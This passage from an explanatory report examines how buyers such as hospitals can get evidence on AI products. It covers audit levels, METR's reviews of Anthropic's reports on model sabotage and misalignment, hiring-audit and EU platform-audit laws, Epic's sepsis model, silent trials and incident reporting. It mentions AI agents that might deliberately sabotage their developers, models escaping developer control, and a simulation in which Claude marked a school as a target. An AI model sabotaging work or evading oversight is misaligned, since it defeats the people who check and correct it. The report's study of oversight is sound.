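| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Also part of the model's internal activity, samples of training and test logs, records of release decisions, and staff from several departments | That the samples are typical and the company is not deceiving the auditor |
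| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Everything inside all models, the training data, and any process or employee | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Also tamper-evident logs, the hardware itself, and sites visited at short notice | That nobody has found a way to cheat that the designers never thought of |

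Answering the hospitals' question about the release rule requires a level 2 audit. At level 1, the auditor reads the rule and largely takes the vendor's word that staff follow it. At level 2, the auditor repeats a sample of the vendor's own tests, reads the release checklists, and compares the written policy with what employees describe. Both levels can expose mistakes and sloppiness, but a vendor that set out to deceive its auditor would probably succeed.

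In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 achievable and expected level 2 to be achievable by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in it. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but were unsure of both dates. They recommend level 1 for all developers of leading models and level 2, as a near-term goal, for the most advanced. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and two work for an insurance start-up, so they could benefit if demand for audits grew. This is a reason for some caution about the dates and costs, which they call very uncertain, but it matters little for the definitions of the levels.

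The higher levels cover the whole company because an accurate audit of one system can still mislead people about the firm. A developer may protect its best-known product well but put weaker safeguards on a special version for one customer, or leave the model's weights poorly protected. It may relax a filter the week after the audit. Two components may also be safe alone but cause harm together, for example when a model that refuses a dangerous request in a chat carries out the same task in small steps as an agent.

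The levels apply to firms that train leading models or substantially extend them. Brundage and colleagues leave out companies that only build on someone else's model, so the triage vendor is not covered. A hospital could still ask its vendor for a similar audit, and the price need not be prohibitive. If a vendor with 200 hospital customers paid for an audit in the level 1 range and divided the whole cost equally among them, each hospital would pay between $1,500 and $3,000.

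### Certificates, security reports and insurance

A vendor that has never had this kind of audit may well have a certificate, and sales staff may present it as proof that the product is safe, but the common certificates cover narrower questions.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work. A certifier checks that the organisation has a policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks and corrects the problems it finds. The standard sets no minimum accuracy for products, so in principle the triage vendor could hold the certificate and sell an assistant that misses one heart attack in five, as long as it had assessed that risk and followed its own procedures. The organisation also chooses which of its activities to certify, so a hospital should check whether the certificate covers the team that makes the assistant.

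In a SOC 2 report, an accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls over its systems and data, such as who can log in and how the company responds to a breach. The report always covers security, and the company can choose to add other subjects, such as privacy. A "type 1" report describes the controls on a single date. For a "type 2" report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period of months. The hospital could learn a good deal from a type 2 report about the safety of its patients' records, but not whether the assistant understands "no chest pain".

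Several leading developers have such security certificates. But *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that outside assurance covered how these companies govern themselves or whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Even on security, the certificates mainly cover what any software company has to protect. According to Brundage and colleagues, methods for checking dangers specific to AI, such as theft of a model's weights or attacks on the model itself, are far less developed.

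Insurance could give someone other than the vendor a reason to want an accurate audit, because an insurer that underestimates a risk has to pay for it. The AI Underwriting Company, the start-up whose staff helped write the assurance levels, has proposed a standard under which insurers could offer better terms to firms that use audited models. But an insurer cares about losses it will have to cover, and it loses nothing if the assistant makes patients wait too long and nobody sues. Some insurers have also begun to exclude harm from AI, so a hospital should ask to see the vendor's exclusions as well as its certificate.

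### What outside reviewers of developers have done

The closest thing so far to an audit of a leading developer is a review of its risk report, in which the developer argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic wrote one in 2025 about the danger that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models might sabotage the company's work. METR (2025) read the draft with and without redactions and obtained more evidence in writing and in conversation. This exchange led to several revisions of both the report and the review. METR judged that the redactions in the public version were justified on balance, which ordinary readers could not have checked without seeing the redacted text. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first level 1 audits.

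METR (2026) did the same for the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, again from an unredacted copy, and reviewed two successive versions. Its May 2026 finding was more critical. Anthropic had argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development, but METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. The finding concerns Anthropic's argument and does not show that the models were dangerous. A buyer who read only the report might have missed this weakness.

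Anthropic largely set the scope of these reviews, because METR was assessing an argument that the company had written. METR had more influence over the scope of a pilot in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and assesses whether AI agents used inside these companies could deliberately cause harm there. METR tested internal models, read their written reasoning and reviewed non-public evidence, then gave each company a private report. According to METR, the companies could decide which of their non-public evidence it disclosed, but had no editorial control over the public report.

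Anthropic went further in October 2026, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the six-member team has company hardware and a place to work, and can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture.

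Two sets of reviews published within three weeks of each other show how much the terms of a review matter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the older terms. They saw only Anthropic's internal version of its August risk report, and the company could veto their review or cut any part of it. Anthropic cut nothing, and the reviewers changed some wording and a point of method but no conclusions.

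The team with deeper access published its findings on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. For the companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to state its highest-level conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

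Because outsiders cannot currently see the redacted evidence, readers depend entirely on METR's judgment of it. METR writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Another expert might have interpreted it differently.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic for readers to depend on it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks accountants' independence rules would probably require METR to step aside. He also considers METR understaffed and argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared the arrangement to regulators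 placing supervisors inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority.

METR published criticism both before and after Gyges wrote, which counts against the idea that it approves whatever it sees. It has relied on donations and has not charged developers for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to models and computing credits. But Gyges is right about authority, because Anthropic invited the reviewers and no law would stop it from ending their access after a finding it disliked. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi points to an alternative. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, may request an outside review of a risk report, though it had not done so for the August report. A reviewer appointed by the trust would be less beholden to the managers under review.

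Most developers have had nothing comparable. Brundage and colleagues, who surveyed practice up to December 2025, knew of no Chinese model that outsiders had tested before release. They also found that Meta, Mistral and xAI had worked less consistently with outside assessors than OpenAI and Anthropic had.

### New York City makes employers publish audits

New York City was the first to require audits of commercial algorithms by law. Since July 2023, it has enforced Local Law 144, which covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, published by DCWP, the city department that enforces the law, employers may use such software only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices.

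The audit centres on the impact ratio. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) defines it as the rate at which the software selects people of one race or gender, divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool recommends 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. American employment lawyers use 0.8 as a rule of thumb, and a lower ratio can prompt an investigation. But the New York law sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 complies as long as it publishes the figure.

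In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) tested how well the law worked for job seekers a few months after enforcement began. They recruited 155 Cornell University students to search 391 employers' websites, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, notices to candidates from 13, and both from only 11.

These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. The law applies only if the software's output replaces human judgment or counts for more than any other factor, and each employer decides for itself whether it does. Two firms could use the same product, and only the one that relied on it more heavily would need an audit. When Wright and colleagues wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. The researchers call this "null compliance" because nobody outside can tell an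 exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

The published audits looked surprisingly good, with only nine of their 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below 0.8. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. Wright and colleagues can't prove that employers hid bad results, but employers had a clear motive. A poor ratio could help someone sue for discrimination, while the penalty for not publishing was at most $1,500 per violation per day, and the city acted only on complaints. The same kind of selection made published drug trials look better than unpublished ones.

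The law puts its duties on the employer, but most employers rent the software, and typically neither they nor the auditors they hire can access the vendor's training data or the tool's inner workings. Hospitals face a similar problem. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) finds that the city's rules leave it to the auditor, or to some future standard, to determine how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also do not settle whether the audit covers the software alone or the whole hiring decision.

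Enforcement was weak too. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, 75% were misrouted and never reached the department. The department had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The department could have consulted the city's technology office but had not. It has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

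### Europe audits the largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act avoids the worst of New York's difficulties. It requires an annual audit of every online platform and search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission names the services covered, so a missing report is obvious. In April 2023 it named the first 19 services, including Facebook, TikTok and Google Search. Their first audit reports became public in late November 2024.

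The audit covers all the Act's main duties, including the duty to assess and reduce the risks that a service, with its recommendation algorithms, creates for users and society. The platform chooses and pays the auditor, and must give it access to data and premises. The Act tries to limit the resulting conflict of interest:

- The fee may not depend on the result.
- The auditor may not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards.
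- No auditor may serve the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

For each duty, the auditor's conclusion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so readers have to go through the individual conclusions to judge how serious the failures are. If the opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to set out what it will change or to justify not following a recommendation. The platform sends the full report to the Commission and, within three months, publishes a version from which it may remove confidential information and details that would endanger security.

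This arrangement gives the findings some force, because the Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act. An employer in New York could publish a very poor impact ratio without owing the city a penalty. But the European auditors must make a vaguer judgment, whether a platform's measures against risk are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", while New York's auditors divide one selection rate by another. Two competent auditors could disagree about that judgment, and a platform that chooses its own auditor may prefer the more lenient one.

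Auditors of AI developers will face a choice between a number that is easy to check but covers little and a broad question that depends on judgment. A hospital buying a triage assistant could ask for both the share of true emergencies the tool catches and an opinion on how the vendor handles updates and complaints.

### Payment, standards, staff and shelf life

Auditors approved the accounts of Enron and Wirecard before both companies collapsed in fraud. Brundage and colleagues partly blame such failures on auditors who earn most of their income from a few large clients. Banning fees that depend on the result does not solve this, since an auditor may still want the client to hire it again. An auditor of AI vendors may also fear losing access to the next model.

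Changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make their reports more accurate. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a two-year experiment that Duflo and colleagues published in 2013, some factories instead got auditors who were assigned at random, paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks on their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the payment alone mattered. Measuring smoke is also much easier than judging a developer's safety practices, so an AI auditor has more room to give a lenient opinion that nobody could prove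 false.

Brundage and colleagues list insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers and a levy on the industry as possible payers for AI audits, without choosing among them. They also suggest limiting how much of an auditor's income may come from one client. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15%, but there are so few leading AI developers that a specialised auditor could hardly stay below it. Payment by customers is the most interesting option for buyers because a group of hospitals, for example, that commissioned an audit together would also choose its scope and could insist on seeing the full report under a non-disclosure agreement.

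Critics also object that there is no agreed standard to audit developers against. Brundage and colleagues concede that existing laws contain few substantive standards and mostly require companies to have a safety policy of some kind. The first standard for outside evaluators, AEF-1, covers areas such as independence, access and conflicts of interest, but does not define a safe model. Auditing a company against its own policy is still useful, as METR's finding about Anthropic's early-warning threshold shows, but it gives companies a reason to write vague or undemanding policies.

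Auditors are scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of leading models at the end of 2025. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research perhaps 20, while the UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. Large accounting and consulting firms could supply people quickly, but most of those people would have to learn the subject. Brundage and colleagues recommend accreditation, extra training for university researchers, and teams in which a lead auditor takes responsibility for the work of specialists. They also want some legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, since a small non-profit could not survive a lawsuit from a developer whose share price fell after a bad report. New York's experience suggests that regulators need experts too, because a regulator that finds one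 problem where others find 17 cannot judge the quality of an audit.

Finally, an audit goes out of date. According to Gomez and colleagues, major models appear roughly every 110 days. A level 2 audit takes months, so the auditor may finish as the model's successor goes on sale. Gomez and colleagues find that conclusions about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around its safeguards. Conclusions about access controls and monitoring last longer, and those about who may approve or stop a release last longest. This suggests auditing a company's procedures at fixed intervals and retesting the model after every important change.

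Gomez and colleagues propose giving part of this work to an internal audit department that reports to the company's board, as banks and listed companies commonly have. Its staff could see more than a visiting team, and see it sooner. But it cannot replace an outside auditor, because its staff work for the company and customers don't receive its reports.

Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's conclusion should name the model version, settings and safeguards it depends on, and lapse automatically when one of them changes materially. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count as material. A hospital could settle this in its contract, for example by treating any change of the underlying model as material until the vendor has repeated the agreed tests.

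### Proposals to require or reward audits

Anthropic says that it and the other companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Such a pledge lets each company choose the auditor, the scope of the audit and the terms of publication.

In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes the bill's system of independent evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each leading developer and its models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours of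 finishing the assessment.

The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's SB 53 calls catastrophic. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model that escaped its developer's control. Anthropic told Politico that the bill set out sensible policies the company had advocated since June.

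Anthropic's leaked draft AI bill angered many safety advocates. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, describes a company used to praise for its caution suddenly having to defend itself. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, and argues that Anthropic's draft might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that evaluators would need no licence, the government would have to prove imminent risk to a court, and the bill would override some state laws. Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

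The lack of a licence for evaluators is a serious weakness when developers pay for their own audits. If anyone can register, a developer can look for an evaluator who asks few questions, and the department has little it can revoke if an evaluator does careless work. Brundage and colleagues recommend a body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The body would set standards, repeat some audits to check their quality, and have the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

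The threshold for action matters just as much. In May, METR criticized a risk report for not supporting its conclusion. Auditors can realistically produce this kind of finding, but it falls far short of proof of an imminent catastrophe, so it would give the government no grounds to block a model under the draft bill. Customers could still act on such a finding, but only if it were published.

Some people would rather encourage audits than require them, by protecting audited developers from certain lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues warn that giving broad legal protection in exchange for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off. They see more promise in public purchasing, where a government could require an audit at a stated level, by an accredited auditor, before it buys AI for health care or defence. This needs no general law, but it would not affect developers that do not sell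 to governments. Demanding more audits than the few qualified auditors could carry out would also encourage hasty ones.

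## Records from use and the buyer's own trials

Some of the most useful evidence about a triage assistant comes from a hospital's own patients and staff, so the hospital can collect it without an auditor. The hospital can test the assistant on past cases before signing, run it in the background for a few months, and keep records once nurses start to use it. None of these records exist when the vendor makes its offer, so the contract must specify who will collect them and who may see them.

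| Evidence | Who usually holds it | Contract term that secures it |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance test on past cases | The hospital has the cases, the vendor has the software | Test access before signing, a named model version and an agreed pass mark |
| Silent trial | The hospital, if it stores the outputs itself | A trial period with a right to walk away and to publish the results |
| Logs of use | Often the vendor, on its own servers | Complete logs on request, in a usable format, for a stated number of years |
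| Incident reports | Hospital, vendor and developer each hold their own | Deadlines for both sides, and warnings about incidents at other customers |
| Notices of model changes | The developer first, then the vendor | Advance notice, and time to run the new version beside the old one |

### Testing on past cases

Before committing to a product, a buyer can run an acceptance test to check whether it meets an agreed standard. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations for radiologists, advises them to test AI tools locally, even those with the CE mark that devices need for sale in the EU. The test data should be new to the developer and match the hospital's own patients and scanning methods. A study covered by the trade publication MedTech Dive found that only 61% of US hospitals that used predictive models in 2023 had evaluated the models' accuracy on their own data.

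Suppose the triage hospital tests the assistant on 3,000 past cases, of which 150 were true emergencies, and it catches 143 of them, or 95%. With so few emergencies, the true rate could be from about 91% to 98%. To estimate the rate to within two percentage points, the hospital would need about 460 emergencies, and so about 9,000 past cases. A vendor that promised 95% could pass or fail the smaller test by luck, so the hospital and the vendor should agree beforehand how large a shortfall counts as a failure.

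They also need to agree on what counts as an emergency and by when the assistant must recognise it. Differences in these definitions explain much of the gap between one vendor's accuracy figures and what a hospital found.

### A sepsis model that missed two cases in three

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs and often kills. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic patient records, released a model in 2018 that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high. By 2021, 170 customers, with hundreds of hospitals between them, were using it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

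Epic reported in its own documents that the model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen hospital stay with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen stay without it. Random guessing would get 0.5, and a perfect model would get 1.

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at their own hospital in 2018 and 2019. They reported an AUC of 0.63 in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. The results below are for the alert threshold the hospital had chosen, which was within Epic's recommended range.

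| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Many of the correct alerts gave doctors no new information. Only 183 of them were for patients who had not received antibiotics in time, so staff would have had to respond to about 38 alerts to find one such patient.

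University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives two reasons for the gap between the AUC figures. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, whose use varies between hospitals and departments. It had also dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs. If a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics, and the score jumps at 12:15, a careless test counts that score as a prediction even though the doctor already suspected sepsis. The Michigan researchers removed scores that came after a clinician had intervened. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study in which the original model did no better than chance on data from before any treatment or tests.

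Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers on the 2021 study, said the two sides had defined sepsis differently, and that Epic's definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to hospitals or patients. He did not accuse Epic of getting its analysis wrong. A vendor can therefore report a figure honestly and still give the buyer very little useful information.

Epic disputed the study in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a team that wants to check many patients, and had ignored the tuning that each hospital must do first. It added that the model would probably have found 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. The complaint about the threshold is weak, because a higher threshold would have cut false alarms but raised the share of missed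 cases above 67%, and it could not have changed the AUC, which covers all possible thresholds. The point about tuning is stronger. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, which found that the model's performance depended on the hospital.

Epic also denied that the model was secret, saying customers could see its full formula, inputs and accuracy figures. If so, hundreds of hospitals had access to Epic's evidence, yet the Michigan researchers described their study, published three years after the model's release, as the first independent validation.

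### What the vendor changed, and a second test

Epic released a revised model in 2022. Company documents obtained by STAT show that Epic now recommended training the model on each hospital's own data before use and was adopting a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis starts (*Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*).

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version of Epic's model on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, each of which had tuned it first. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The original model's AUC on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and was lower than the new version's at every site.

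| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged encounters with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

One hospital cannot simply copy another's settings. Michigan would have missed far more of its cases with Emory's threshold of 37. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting infections that patients arrive with than infections they develop in hospital, which are more common at the large specialist centres.

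The last row of the table is easy to overlook. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on the model in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. At Michigan, those patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. A model that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches about 42% of the total.

The unit of counting matters as much as the exclusions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, another test of the revised model, reported an AUC of 0.86 when each hospital stay counted once and 0.62 when each prediction counted separately. Counting by stay typically uses the patient's highest score, so the model gets credit for a high score even if it came long before the patient fell ill. Nurses handle alerts one at a time, and about 24 were false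 for each true one. A contract that promises "an AUC of at least 0.85" without naming the unit would let the vendor pick the better figure.

### Running the tool in silence

Wong and colleagues tested the revised model after it had gone live, which could have made it look more accurate than it was. They identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and cultures, and an alert may prompt a doctor to place those orders. The rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after the switch, so this bias was probably small. The researchers would have preferred to run both models without showing anyone the results, but the hospitals depended on the alerts.

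This is easier for a buyer that has not yet started using a tool. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* defines silent deployment as running a tool on current patients and logging its outputs without showing them to decision-makers. In the triage hospital, the assistant would rate arriving patients while nurses triaged everyone as before. The hospital would later compare the ratings with what turned out to be wrong with each patient. If the department sees 100 patients a day and five are emergencies, the trial would record 150 emergencies in a month and 460 in about three months.

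A silent trial tests the assistant on what patients type, spelling mistakes included, and only on information available at that moment. It can also show whether the software is too slow or loses its connection to the patient records. The hospital has to decide beforehand what to do if the assistant detects a heart attack that the nurse has missed, since nobody is supposed to be looking at its ratings. A doctor could check the most urgent ratings within minutes, although the trial would then not be completely silent.

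There is little agreement on how to run such trials. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 of them among 891 articles from 2015 to 2025, but no formal guidelines. Most of the trials reported the AUC or similar measures, but far fewer checked the outputs against what clinicians at the site had established about the patients. The University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* describes a project that is now writing guidance. In the meantime, a hospital should budget for experienced staff to review the outcomes, including those of some patients whom neither the nurse nor the assistant considered urgent.

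### Logs and changes of model

A silent trial cannot show what nurses will do with the suggestions, so the hospital needs a live pilot and a log of which ones staff accept, change or override.

Gold Coast Hospital and Health Service in Australia ran a 16-week trial of an AI scribe, which listens to appointments and drafts the notes. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports that clinicians accepted 58% of the drafts without changes and that some drafts contained hallucinations or other errors. The acceptance rate is hard to interpret because clinicians may accept a draft without reading it properly. The triage hospital could distinguish correct suggestions from those accepted without proper checking by having a second nurse assess a random sample of patients without seeing the assistant's suggestions.

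Pilots can also be too short to inform the purchase. Some clinicians quoted in *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* said they did not have enough time to assess the scribes on trial before their hospital decided.

The log should record the model version behind each suggestion. Otherwise, if nurses suddenly start to override the assistant more often, the hospital cannot tell whether an update caused the change. Advance notice of updates helps only if the hospital uses the time to test. The US government now seeks a 30-day overlap for major versions. That would give the triage hospital about 150 emergencies on which to compare the old and new models, enough to reveal a large drop in accuracy but not a small one.

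Hospitals may also keep using an old model after the vendor has improved it. Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the revised sepsis model in August 2025, but that more than 100 organisations still used the original. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* recommends that hospitals keep monitoring a vendor's tool after installation and adjust its thresholds when needed. This would give them a regular opportunity to reconsider whether to keep using it.

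### Who has to report an incident

A log may record that a nurse overrode the assistant, but someone still has to notice that a patient was harmed and tell the people who can prevent it from happening again. The AI laws in the EU, California and New York require developers of the most advanced models to report certain serious incidents, with initial deadlines ranging from one to 15 days, but developers can't report an incident in a hospital if they haven't been told about it. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will also require an organisation that uses a high-risk system to inform the provider of a serious incident immediately, and then the authorities. Little is public so far about what companies have reported under these laws, and California's first annual summary is not due until 2027.

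Incident reporting has a longer history in medical devices. In the United States, manufacturers normally have 30 days to tell the FDA about a death or serious injury that a device may have caused, or a malfunction that could cause one if it happened again. They have five working days if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Hospitals have ten working days to report such a death to the FDA and the manufacturer.

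If the triage assistant does not count as a medical device, the hospital needs equivalent reporting duties in its contract. The vendor could promise to warn the hospital within 72 hours of learning about a dangerous failure at any customer, and the hospital could promise to report failures at its own site just as quickly.

### What reports on medical AI leave out

In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Babic, Cohen and colleagues examined the FDA's public database of device problems and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 that they could link to AI devices. Most concerned just two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood sugar monitor. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the database, because it does not record how often anyone uses a device. The makers of these two products may also have been unusually diligent about reporting, so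 the counts do not show that the products were especially dangerous.

Many reports lacked basic facts. None gave the location of the event, 73% did not say whether the person reporting was a health professional, and 32% had no date, compared with 22% of reports on medical devices in general. The categories could also be misleading. Both events in the "death" category were deaths that, according to the reports, had nothing to do with the device. In another case, the database recorded an injury after a heart analysis wrongly came back negative, but the manufacturer traced the error to a human analyst.

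Better forms would fix some of this, but the system also takes reports one patient at a time, and many faults in AI show up only across a group. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that tells each of 100 patients they have an 80% chance of a disease that only 30 of them have. The device is badly wrong, but no single patient's result proves it, because someone with an 80% chance of having the disease may still be healthy. A gradual loss of accuracy as the patient population changes isn't a reportable event either, nor is a triage tool so unhelpful that doctors ignore it. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers report every three months on changes to their training data and to the conditions in which people use the device. A hospital could ask its vendor for the same reports.

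Hospitals rarely report adverse events involving medical devices. According to *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024*, medical institutions file only about 0.5% of the reports in the FDA's database, which covers all devices, compared with 3.3% to 8.6% in Israel. Possible reasons include unclear procedures and staff who do not know they should report. Reports about AI devices are also hard to find. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases* notes that device classifications lack codes for AI, so its researchers had to pick out the relevant reports partly by hand.

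A lack of reports is weak evidence of safety. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. They searched the FDA's database and the safety notices of 18 European countries, and found nothing on 826 of the devices. Of the 43 devices in the study that had been recalled, 22 were among those 826, so a buyer who had checked both sources would have found no warning about them. The researchers searched by product and company name, so they may have missed some reports.

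Evidence available before a sale was a little more informative. Recalls affected 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. The numbers are small and other differences between the devices may explain part of the gap, but a hospital can easily ask whether such a study exists. Half of the recalls came more than 458 days after authorisation, so a one-year contract could end before a problem appeared.

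Public collections of AI failures fill a few of the gaps. The AI Incident Database has an entry on Epic's sepsis model that includes *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022). But that case became known because researchers published their results and journalists wrote about them. A hospital's complaint made only to Epic would have left no public record.

### When the buyer holds the records

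Sometimes the buyer has evidence that the developer lacks. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike on an elementary school in Minab killed an estimated 120 children. According to *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026), US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war using an AI platform that runs Anthropic's model, Claude. The platform was Maven, made by Palantir.

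In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that he did not know what role Claude had played in the strike. He also said that the use had not violated the company's policies, because a human makes the final decision. Without the military's records, he could not establish how far the people who approved the strike had relied on Claude's output.

Other accounts differ on what was at fault. Newsweek wrote in November that press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir said there was no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true if the software worked as designed on old information and people trusted the result too much. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, and the public evidence does not show whether Claude contributed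 to the choice of target.

IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026) reports that the testing company Vals AI later ran battlefield simulations in which Claude Opus 5.5 marked an Iranian primary school as a military target in 69% to 72% of the trials. This is a reason to worry about using that model to select targets, but it is not evidence about what an earlier model did in February.

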